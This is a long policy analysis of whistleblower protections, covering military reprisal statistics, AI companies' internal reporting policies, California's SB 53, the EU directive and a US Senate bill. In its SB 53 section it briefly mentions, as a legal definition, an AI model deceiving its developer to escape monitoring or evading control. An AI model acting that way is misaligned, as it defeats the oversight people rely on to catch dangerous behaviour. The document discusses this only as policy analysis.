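The boards that correct military records can decide for themselves whether reprisal occurred, so they could be a useful check on inspectors general. GAO followed the cases of 131 service members whose complaints inspectors general had upheld. Only 25 applied to a board, and 20 of those received at least part of what they wanted. The boards removed poor ratings and reprimands, awarded one person a Bronze Star that a superior had withheld, and backdated a Navy petty officer's promotion with pay.

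The other five apparently got nothing, even though an inspector general had found reprisal. The Navy's records were unclear on two of them. But these cases show only that the boards were less generous than the inspectors general. GAO's figures cannot show whether inspectors general miss reprisal, because they do not cover how often boards find it after an inspector general has rejected the complaint.

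Boards would be an imperfect check in any case, because they give the inspector general's findings significant weight, as their officials told GAO.

A high rate of upheld complaints would not prove that reporters are safe. In the same figures, 15% of the 131 people who won got a remedy from a board. Some of the rest had no damaged record to correct, and others may have got help elsewhere.

### Would an easier test lead to more upheld complaints?

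If reprisal is simply hard to prove, complainants should win more often where the employer has a heavier burden of proof. That burden is heavier in cases brought by federal civil servants than in those brought by soldiers.

Yet inspectors general upheld civilian and military complaints at almost the same rate. The Defense Department's inspector general upheld the complaint in six of its 27 full investigations for civil servants, or 22%. In the military cases from the 2012 audit, inspectors general upheld about 21%.

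This is poor evidence that the burden of proof makes no difference. The cases come from different years, and inspectors general inside the services handled most of the military ones. The department's office hand-picked the civil servants' cases, and there were only 27, so one more upheld complaint would have raised the rate by almost four percentage points. An easier test can also change the mix of complaints. Civil servants may file weaker ones because they have a better chance of winning, while agencies may settle the strong ones or take more care before punishing anyone. The rate could then stay the same even though the test protects people better.

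In fiscal year 2015, the Office of Special Counsel closed 546 cases from Defense Department civil servants and investigated 53, according to GAO. That is about 10%, compared with 29% of the military cases in the earlier audit. But civil servants lose less than soldiers when their cases aren't investigated, because they can still appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and soldiers cannot.

For a fairer comparison, investigators could decide the same set of files under each test and count how many results changed.

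### What happens to people who report sexual assault

Surveys can reach people who never file a reprisal complaint. The Defense Department regularly surveys service members about sexual assault and harassment, and asks those who reported an assault how others treated them afterwards. In the *2025 Workplace Experiences Survey*, Klauberg, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) asked three questions each about professional reprisal, ostracism and maltreatment. The survey was voluntary, and the results are estimates for the whole active-duty force.

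About 34% of the women and 16% of the men who had experienced an assault in the past year reported it to the military. Of those who reported, 17% of women and 19% of men described behaviour that met the legal criteria for retaliation, down from 2023, while 36% of women and 38% of men described retaliatory behaviour that did not meet the criteria.

Together, these estimates suggest that roughly 900 active-duty members in a single year reported an assault and then experienced what would count as retaliation if their accounts were right. Inspectors general upheld 34 reprisal and restriction complaints of all kinds in one recent year. The two numbers measure different things, because the survey includes ostracism and maltreatment, and many of the 900 may never have filed a reprisal complaint. But the gap is large enough that retaliation is probably more common than upheld complaints are.

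Even when everyone is honest, people may perceive retaliation that an investigator cannot prove. Suppose the other mechanics stop talking to Marsh after she reports the missing inspections. She experiences retaliation, but she may have no reprisal case unless her superiors take part or knowingly let it continue. Or suppose Captain Doyle is furious with her but would have removed her from the course for lateness anyway. She reasonably connects his anger with the loss of her place. The survey researchers could apply the legal criteria to her answers, but they could not ask Doyle for his attendance records.

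People who report concerns can also suffer reprisal without noticing it. If Doyle quietly told a promotion panel that Marsh was unreliable, she might never suspect him, and would say in a survey that nothing had happened.

Personnel records avoid some of these problems. *The Relationship Between Sexual Harassment and Sexual Assault and Career Outcomes* (2025), by the Pentagon's Office of People Analytics, used them to follow people who had answered a 2016 survey through five years of their careers. Among those who had been sexually assaulted, people who reported it had almost twice the odds of leaving active duty in both the second and third years as people who did not, and about half the odds of promotion in the second year. For example, if 10% of those who did not report left in one of those years, about 17% of those who reported would leave.

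The researchers controlled for rank, age, sex, race, marital status, years of service, branch and, for enlisted members, aptitude test scores. They found no significant difference in demotions or in actions against security clearances. Reporting was significantly associated with worse results in only three of 22 comparisons across five outcomes, but at the strict threshold they used, chance alone would usually produce no such associations.

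Retaliation is one possible cause. Another is that people report the worst assaults, and that these drive people out of the military whether or not anyone retaliates. Restricted reports allow a partial test, because they give victims access to support without notifying their commanders or starting an investigation. If commanders' retaliation caused the damage, people who filed restricted reports should do better than those who reported openly. The researchers found no significant difference. This is some evidence against retaliation as the main cause, though the groups may have been too small to reveal a moderate difference, and news of a restricted report can still spread.

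Reports of sexual assault also differ from other reports because the reporter is usually the victim, and colleagues may take sides in a way they would not over falsified inspection records. These figures are therefore at best a rough guide to what happens to people who report fraud or a safety problem.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A similar study could track everyone who makes a protected disclosure. Researchers would match each reporter with colleagues of the same rank, job and length of service who had similar evaluations before the report. Earlier evaluations matter because some people are already in conflict with their superior when they report a problem. The researchers would then compare promotions, pay and departures over the next five years.

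The most useful group to study would be people whose reprisal complaints investigators rejected. If their careers went about as well as their matched colleagues' careers, most of their complaints were probably weak, or the harm was short-lived. If they fell behind about as far as people whose complaints investigators upheld, investigators were probably missing real reprisals. Including reporters who never complained of reprisal would help test whether the rules deter it, because most reporters should do about as well as their colleagues if the rules work.

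A blind re-review of dismissed complaints would test the investigators more directly. The reviewers in 2011 knew what the original investigators had decided, which may have influenced them in either direction. In a blind re-review, an outside body would take a random sample of dismissed files, mix in some upheld ones, remove the original decisions, and have two reviewers judge each file independently.

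Such a review could be fairly small. In the model with no false positives, investigators dismiss 980 of the 1,000 complaints. If there were only 20 true cases, none of the dismissed complaints would be true. If there were 200, then 180 of the dismissed complaints would be true, and a random sample of 100 dismissed complaints would contain about 18 true ones.

However, reviewers can't find evidence that nobody collected, and case files with too little evidence were the main problem in 2011. An inspector general could address this by fully investigating a random one in 20 of the complaints that the office was about to dismiss. That would mean 49 extra investigations for every 1,000 complaints. If 200 of those 1,000 complaints were true, about nine of the 49 would be cases of reprisal that the office would otherwise have missed.

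## What do AI companies' own reporting channels promise?

An employee of an AI company who raises a concern usually starts with a policy that the company wrote and can change, whereas a soldier who complains of reprisal can rely on a procedure set by Congress. OpenAI has published its full reporting policy, and Anthropic has published part of its policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by January 2026, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a review by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

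All five companies say they forbid retaliation, but they say much less about who decides whether it has occurred. None is known to promise that employees will get back what they lose through retaliation.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI published the first public version of its policy on raising concerns, a three-page document, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements (OpenAI, 2024). On 12 January 2026 it replaced that version with a much longer Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), which it does not appear to have revised since.

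In an invented case, Varga, who tests models at OpenAI, finds that a new model gives real help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and she thinks the planned safeguards are too weak. Her managers have seen her results and plan to release the model next week, which no law forbids.

The policy covers Varga whether she is an employee, an intern or a contractor. It mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union, whose law protects them. If she resigned in San Francisco and then reported the model, the policy would not clearly protect her.

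Varga's concern also qualifies, because OpenAI accepts any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Its examples include weak safeguards and breaches of its Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. This is a big improvement on 2024, when the policy's AI safety category covered only violations of law, regulation or company policy. OpenAI then treated objections to a launch as concerns about "business or policy decisions" and referred them to the responsible team, so it could have sent Varga's report to the people planning the release.

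OpenAI still prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions, but Varga can report to the Compliance team or its reporting service, the Integrity Line, at any time. The process then depends on how Compliance classifies her report. If the report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety policy, investigators collect documents and interview people. If it raises a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with subject experts, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

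The review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. Compliance could therefore close Varga's case once it confirmed that the responsible executives had read her results, without judging whether the release was safe. Compliance can also take the case to senior leaders or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but Varga has no right to insist on that. OpenAI is right that experts can disagree in good faith and that somebody has to decide. Still, its process is closer to a government dissent channel that only informs leaders than to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panels.

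An employee may also struggle to tell which process applies. For example, someone who discovers that a required test never took place may not know whether a colleague forgot it or skipped it deliberately, which would be misconduct.

The difference affects how soon the employee hears back. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended, so Varga might hear nothing until after the release. The 2024 version had no deadlines, so this is an improvement, though mostly for people reporting misconduct.

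Varga can report anonymously, and the Integrity Line lets Compliance send her questions without learning who she is. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify her. But if only four people ran the pathogen tests, her managers could probably guess who had reported, as Captain Doyle could with Sergeant Marsh. The 2024 version prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. The main text of the 2026 version is weaker because it omits this prohibition and says only that OpenAI will respect requests for anonymity.

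### Who would decide whether OpenAI retaliated?

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and many disputes would depend on whether that exception applies. If Varga's manager moved her off pathogen testing, supposedly for slow work, an investigator would have to decide whether that was the real reason. The policy sets no standard of proof for this and does not specify which side must prove its case.

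OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct, so Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams would normally check for conflicts of interest and then investigate. The investigator then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI does not explain who that manager would be if Varga accused an executive. It may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, but does not commit to doing so in every case against a senior leader.

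Under OpenAI's policy, anyone who retaliates can face discipline, including dismissal. The policy does not mention giving Varga her old work back or compensating her for lost pay or equity. OpenAI may check on her 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes, which would catch a quick second reprisal but not a poor performance rating at the end of the year.

OpenAI's policy offers an employee more protection if she reports to the authorities. The 2024 version said that the company did not prohibit reports to government agencies. The new version says that employees may report to outside authorities, including Congress and the California Attorney General, without telling the company, and that the company protects them from retaliation for doing so in good faith.

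Journalists and independent researchers are not authorities, and OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. In a statement about the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) justified keeping trade secrets confidential by citing the technology's importance for US national security. Safety researchers may also talk to outside experts as part of their jobs, and the policy gives little guidance on how much they can say. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

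In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new way to report safety issues internally. On the same day, OpenAI described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* how it would track, investigate and disclose cases of models acting against their developers' intentions. The framework could help get dangers addressed, but it covers how models behave rather than how the company treats employees who report that behaviour.

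### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) sets out the main terms. Employees, board members and apparently some research partners can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for managing dangers from its models. Policies that Anthropic had not published cover other concerns.

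If Varga worked at Anthropic, this published policy would help her only if releasing the model broke the company's own rules. It would not help her argue that the rules were too weak. Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by revising those rules, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The company's unpublished policies may still protect her. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, that its protections extend to credible safety concerns about conduct that breaks no specific policy.

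At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. If the report is about the officer, it goes to the company's president instead. Employees can report anonymously through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX.

A founder who understands the science and has the authority to delay a release may well resolve a concern faster than a compliance team. But the officer oversees the rules that the employee says Anthropic broke, so even a report that does not name him may reflect badly on him. The alternative recipient is another top executive, so an employee who thinks the whole leadership is ignoring the rules might reasonably want to go to the board.

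Anthropic says it will check compliance with its policy through continuing monitoring and internal and external reviews, a promise that OpenAI's policy lacks. AIWI called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to make such a public commitment, though Anthropic had not explained what it would measure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public reporting policy, pointing to Google's code of conduct and mentioning several internal policies. The institute classed the policy as non-public. The code describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and contractors. In its survey answers, Google DeepMind went further than OpenAI had in 2024. It said that it acknowledged reports within seven days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90, and that reporters could go to regulators if it missed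 those deadlines. Outsiders cannot check those terms, though employees may be able to read them.

Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the institute could not find. The code forbids retaliation and describes how Meta investigates complaints. Meta also runs an integrity line.

xAI disclosed the least. It said its policy covered violations of law and regulation, but did not claim to cover lawful dangers, so Varga's concern might not qualify there. It also said that its policy specified no penalties for people who retaliate, no procedure for investigating retaliation and no remedies.

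The table combines the two published policies with companies' survey answers and the institute's findings from November 2025. Meta did not answer the survey, so its column is the least certain.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on breaches of its scaling rules | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct | None |
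| Safety concerns where no law is broken | Covered | Covered, partly by unpublished policies | Covered, by its own account | No specific protection found | Not listed as covered |
| Former staff | In the EU | Covered, by its own account | Covered, by its own account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Main recipient | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | Channels in the code | Integrity line and other channels | Managers, HR or Legal |
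| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, without specified technical safeguards |
| Who judges a retaliation complaint | Internal investigators, with a manager agreeing the outcome | Designated investigators, not named in its survey answer | Designated investigators, not named in its survey answer | Unclear | No procedure specified |
| Does the judge answer to executives who might be accused? | Reporting line not published | Unclear; breach reports go to top executives | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Compliance and Legal oversee the channel |
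| Reports to authorities | Protected | Protected, by its own account | Protected, by its own account | Partly addressed | Protected, by its own account |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the institute that their investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. This is reassuring if true, but an investigator may still depend on the accused executive for a bonus, a budget or a job. None of the four said its policy specified remedies such as reinstatement or compensation, although the survey offered that as an option.

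### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing systems from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

| Group | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
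| Investigation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oversight and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **4.9** | **4.8** | **4.7** | **2.2** | **1.0** |

The top three companies scored well on the scope of their promises but poorly on the procedures for carrying them out. Every company scored zero on letting people who report concerns appeal, on protecting the people who handle reports, and on monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba scored 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

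Some of OpenAI's scores are out of date because of its new policy. It received zeros on acknowledging reports within seven days and on giving feedback within three months, but it now has deadlines for both, at least for reports of misconduct. Full marks on these two criteria would raise its overall score from 4.8 to about 5.6. Anthropic received a zero on the accessibility of its policy. Full marks on that criterion would raise its overall score from 4.7 to about 5.0, though it probably deserves less than full marks because it published only part of its rules.

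OpenAI received a high score of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other routes fail, but this looks too generous. OpenAI told the institute that it broadly protected such disclosures, but the passage it quoted as support was about government agencies. Its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct and mentions protection for public disclosure only in the EU appendix. Changing the 10 to a zero would lower OpenAI's overall score by about 0.3.

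Google's score depends on how much one trusts its survey answers. The institute gave it 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback, even though Google DeepMind claimed to have deadlines for both. Full marks on both would raise Google's score to about 5.6 as well. The order of the top three therefore means very little, but the gap between them and the other two is large enough to take seriously.

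### AIWI's review of OpenAI

AIWI examined OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of legal and governance experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. In January 2026, AIWI found that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It praised the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the deadlines, and called the policy more comprehensive than any other frontier AI company's. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's comments, so they may have had little influence on the changes.

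AIWI still found large gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not show that Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and executives. Employees who disagree with an outcome cannot appeal it and have no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outside the EU appendix, OpenAI does not promise to get a reporter's consent before sharing their identity. The policy also leaves out several commitments that AIWI says California law requires, including monthly updates to some reporters.

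The most basic problem is that an employee may be unable to enforce the policy. AIWI points out that a company's promise not to retaliate gives employees a legal right only if the company says it does and its employment contracts do not cancel that right. The at-will contracts common at US technology companies often cancel it. An employee like Varga might prove that OpenAI broke its policy and still have no claim in court, unless a statute also protected her.

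AIWI is not a neutral assessor. In July 2025 it launched *Publish Your Policies*, a campaign with more than 35 signatories that presses AI companies to release their whistleblowing rules. Its founder also co-wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary arguing that AI companies share only what they want to under voluntary self-policing. The campaign gives AIWI reason both to praise companies that publish and to keep finding faults. But anyone can check most of its criticisms of OpenAI against the company's policy, and those hold up.

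AIWI warns about the risks of internal reporting, citing a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, involve people who first reported internally. This figure doesn't measure how dangerous any particular company's channel is, because most people start internally anyway, including about 75% of those whose cases succeeded at the commission in 2021, and an employer can't easily punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about. The figure is still a good reason to see a lawyer before reporting something serious, as AIWI recommends.

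### Do companies publish what happens to reports?

No frontier AI company is known to publish regular figures on how many reports it receives, how it resolves them or how many reporters complain of retaliation. AIWI's open call, *AI Companies*, ranks publishing a policy's results as a higher level of transparency than publishing the policy itself. Anthropic has come closest to that higher level by informally giving some information about use of its channel to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, as part of a review of Anthropic's scaling rules.

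The military's figures are hard to interpret, but they at least show delays and rejected complaints. An OpenAI employee cannot find out whether Compliance usually meets its 30-day target or has ever upheld a retaliation complaint against a senior manager.

Companies have given few reasons for this secrecy. In the institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic said only that it expected to publish more soon. Google DeepMind and xAI did not explain why their policies were private, and Meta had not explained its decision publicly. Transformer reported that neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent company, responded when it asked whether they would publish their policies. One company, which AIWI would not name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

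Transformer described executives' fear that staff will release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. That fear is a reason to limit what employees may disclose, but not to hide internal reporting rules, which contain no technical secrets.

Companies have a better case for keeping figures private, because if a company received two retaliation complaints in a year, colleagues might work out who had made them. A company could reduce that risk by publishing combined figures for several years. A high number of reports can be a sign that people trust the channel, though executives may worry that it would look bad. A George Washington University study that AIWI cites, covering nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, though the reports may not have caused this. Publishing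 is also practical, since 54% of companies in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch firms released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

Some evidence suggests that employees don't know enough about these channels to use them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies, and many did not know about or understand their employer's system. The interviews can't show how common this is across the industry. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically told when an employee took training on how to report a concern. If so, an employee could attract a manager's attention just by taking the training.

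## What does the law give someone who reports an AI risk?

An employee who can't enforce her company's reporting policy may still have rights under a statute. Since 1 January 2026, California has had whistleblower rules written for frontier AI companies. The European Union applies its general whistleblower law to breaches of its AI Act. A broader American bill is before Congress.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

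California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The act's whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

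The rules protect only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an incident might be a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Varga, the invented tester who found that a new model gives real help with growing a pathogen, would qualify. A recruiter probably wouldn't, and the definition does not mention contractors or former staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. "Illusion" is a fair description for most of a company's workforce, but the law gives safety researchers considerably more protection.

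A covered employee can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

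Varga has to prove only that she had reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not that anyone will die. But the single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up one victim at a time. A chatbot that encouraged suicidal users could contribute to more than 50 deaths in a year without coming near the threshold.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework now violates state law, and the rule on violations covers employees who report it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that skipping the steps in a published safety policy could be legal, and SB 53 closes most of that gap. Employees can also report materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

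California's general whistleblower statute protects employees outside the covered group who report violations of SB 53. Neither law protects them if they warn about a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

### Reporting under SB 53, and suing afterwards

A covered employee can report to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The last option is narrower than it needs to be, because a compliance officer who doesn't work on safety incidents might not be a covered employee. The list leaves out journalists, outside researchers and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office has to run a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. An employee who used that mechanism would probably have to rely on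 the general statute for protection.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and its response. This improves on the policy OpenAI published in January 2026, under which Varga might hear nothing until a review of her safety concern had ended, but a monthly update is little use when the release is next week. The company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with any officer or director accused in the report. The directors could not later claim that nobody had told them, but nothing in SB 53 requires them to decide anything or give reasons.

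If the company punishes her, Varga can sue. The burdens of proof are essentially the same as for civil servants like Raiszadeh, so the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing even if she hadn't reported the risk. That standard is much more favorable to employees than the test Sergeant Marsh faced in the Army.

She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. The temporary order could matter more than the burden of proof, because military investigations have often taken well over a year, and by then a researcher's project has finished without her. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

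SB 53 is less specific about what a whistleblower can recover. It lets a court award legal fees, but Varga would have to use other California law to seek lost pay or equity. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation of the transparency rules, but those fines do not apply to retaliation.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing each year. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the law overall but welcomed its recognition that employees need reminding of their rights. This modest duty could do a lot of good, since many insiders told AIWI that they did not know or understand their employer's system.

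The first public figures on how employees use SB 53 are due on 1 January 2027, when the Attorney General must begin sending the legislature and the governor an annual report. It will contain anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The law does not require figures on internal reports or retaliation claims, so nobody will be able to calculate a substantiation rate from the annual report. The law also exempts individual employee reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot get them through a records request.

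### New York dropped its protections

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on the same day as that first report and contains no whistleblower rules. An earlier version protected employees, contractors and subcontractors who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed that section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal earlier, but Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* confirms that the final act lacks the protections.

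New York's general whistleblower law gives New Yorkers some protection. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, but Tech Policy Press singles out New York's as an exception.

### The European rules

The European Union's whistleblower law is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which each member state has to turn into national law. It protects a much wider group than SB 53. Besides employees, it covers the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people who work for contractors and suppliers. To be protected, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists. An act that is technically legal but defeats the purpose of the rules also counts as a breach.

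Every company with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. A worker can skip this channel and go straight to a national authority, which also has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to respond, or six if it can justify the delay. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, the worker can go public. She can do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

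At the first step, the directive's burden of proof favours the worker even more than California's does. She has to show only that she made a report and suffered some detriment. The court must then presume retaliation, and whoever took the detrimental action has to prove that it was based on "duly justified grounds". Under the directive, Marsh would not have to show that Captain Doyle knew about her report. But the directive doesn't specify how strong the employer's evidence must be, so a national court might accept a weaker explanation than a Californian court would.

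Member states must provide full compensation and access to interim relief, and no contract can take these rights away. A worker who reveals a trade secret is not liable if she had reasonable grounds to think that revealing it was necessary to expose a breach.

The AI Act adopts these rules in one sentence, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. According to Koivula and Koch, the directive explicitly covers breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. They give the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. They think it is unclear whether a report about risks from a model used only internally would qualify. This gap is serious because a company may use its most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

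The EU AI Act also imposes fewer duties for now than its drafters planned, so there are fewer breaches to report. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has run a reporting tool since November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that people with a professional connection to a model's provider can send reports anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff receive all the reports, and that the office has committed to acknowledge them within seven days and normally report back within three months. AIWI advised on the channel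 but says it cannot verify the confidentiality protections in practice.

Someone in San Francisco can also use the tool, but EU law would protect her from her employer only if it governed her contract. Her main safeguard would be anonymity.

How well the directive works depends on the country. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found in April that all 27 member states had passed laws to implement the directive, but none fully complied with it. It also noted concern about a German ruling that limited protection for people who report externally. A worker in Berlin would therefore be wise to get advice on German law before relying on the directive's free choice between internal and external channels.

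### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) as S. 1792 in May 2025. The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. The second is an "AI violation", which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

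Varga's position calls for the second half of that definition, under which the danger could be lawful and would not have to threaten 50 people. The bill would also apply to almost any employer in commerce, not just frontier developers, so a nurse who believed that a hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by its diagnostic AI could use it.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would also protect those who tell a supervisor, or someone else at their employer whom they reasonably believe can address the problem, but not those who tell a journalist.

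A person who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures and burdens of proof that the bill borrows from an aviation whistleblower law. Those burdens are essentially the same as SB 53's. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury.

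If a researcher won her case under the bill, she would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity, so a researcher whose shares were worth more than her salary would have to argue that compensatory damages include them. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

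AIWI wants Congress to strengthen the bill in three ways:

- forbid employers to impede or discourage reports, including through confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements
- let judges order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation
- protect public disclosure when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

The ban on discouraging reports is the most useful of these. Under the current text, an agreement waiving an employee's rights would be unenforceable, but a company could still ask her to sign one, and she may well believe it is binding if she hasn't seen a lawyer.

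S. 1792 does not appear to have left committee. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* still showed it with the Senate's health, education and labour committee in June 2026. That month, two of its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Tech Policy Press considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. If Congress passes neither before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next Congress. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

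Congress could also remove SB 53's protections by overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override such laws, though its effect on SB 53 would depend on its wording. The risk may have fallen since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December, none of which would override stronger state laws.

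### Military and classified work

Most of these rules give less protection when the customer is a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Suppose a company adapts a model to help the Pentagon choose targets, and a tester in California believes it will mistake a crowded market for a barracks. Under SB 53, lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk. The statute also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. The tester may not be allowed to read that contract, and so may be unable to tell whether California law protects her.

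The EU directive leaves national security to member states and does not override their rules on classified information. It also excludes reports about defence procurement unless a specific EU law covers them. S. 1792, by contrast, would protect people who report a danger to national security. But it would protect only lawful acts, so they would have to keep classified details within approved channels.

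People in this position mostly have to fall back on the older reprisal laws, and their job determines which one applies:

| Reporter | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier who uses the targeting system | Military Whistleblower Protection Act | Low burden of proof for the service, and no right to sue |
| Intelligence analyst | Presidential directive PPD-19 and title 50 of the U.S. Code | Inspectors general decide, and few findings of reprisal are public |
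| Defence contractor's employee | Complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general | The inspector general can only recommend a remedy |
| Intelligence contractor's employee | Similar protection to an agency employee's, since 2018 | The same as for the analyst |

Unlike a Californian tester, a soldier can tell an inspector general or a member of Congress anything she may lawfully say, without first deciding whether the system might injure as many as 50 people. An intelligence analyst has less freedom than the soldier, because a difference of opinion about public policy does not count as an urgent concern, and a decision to rely on AI for some task could easily look like policy.

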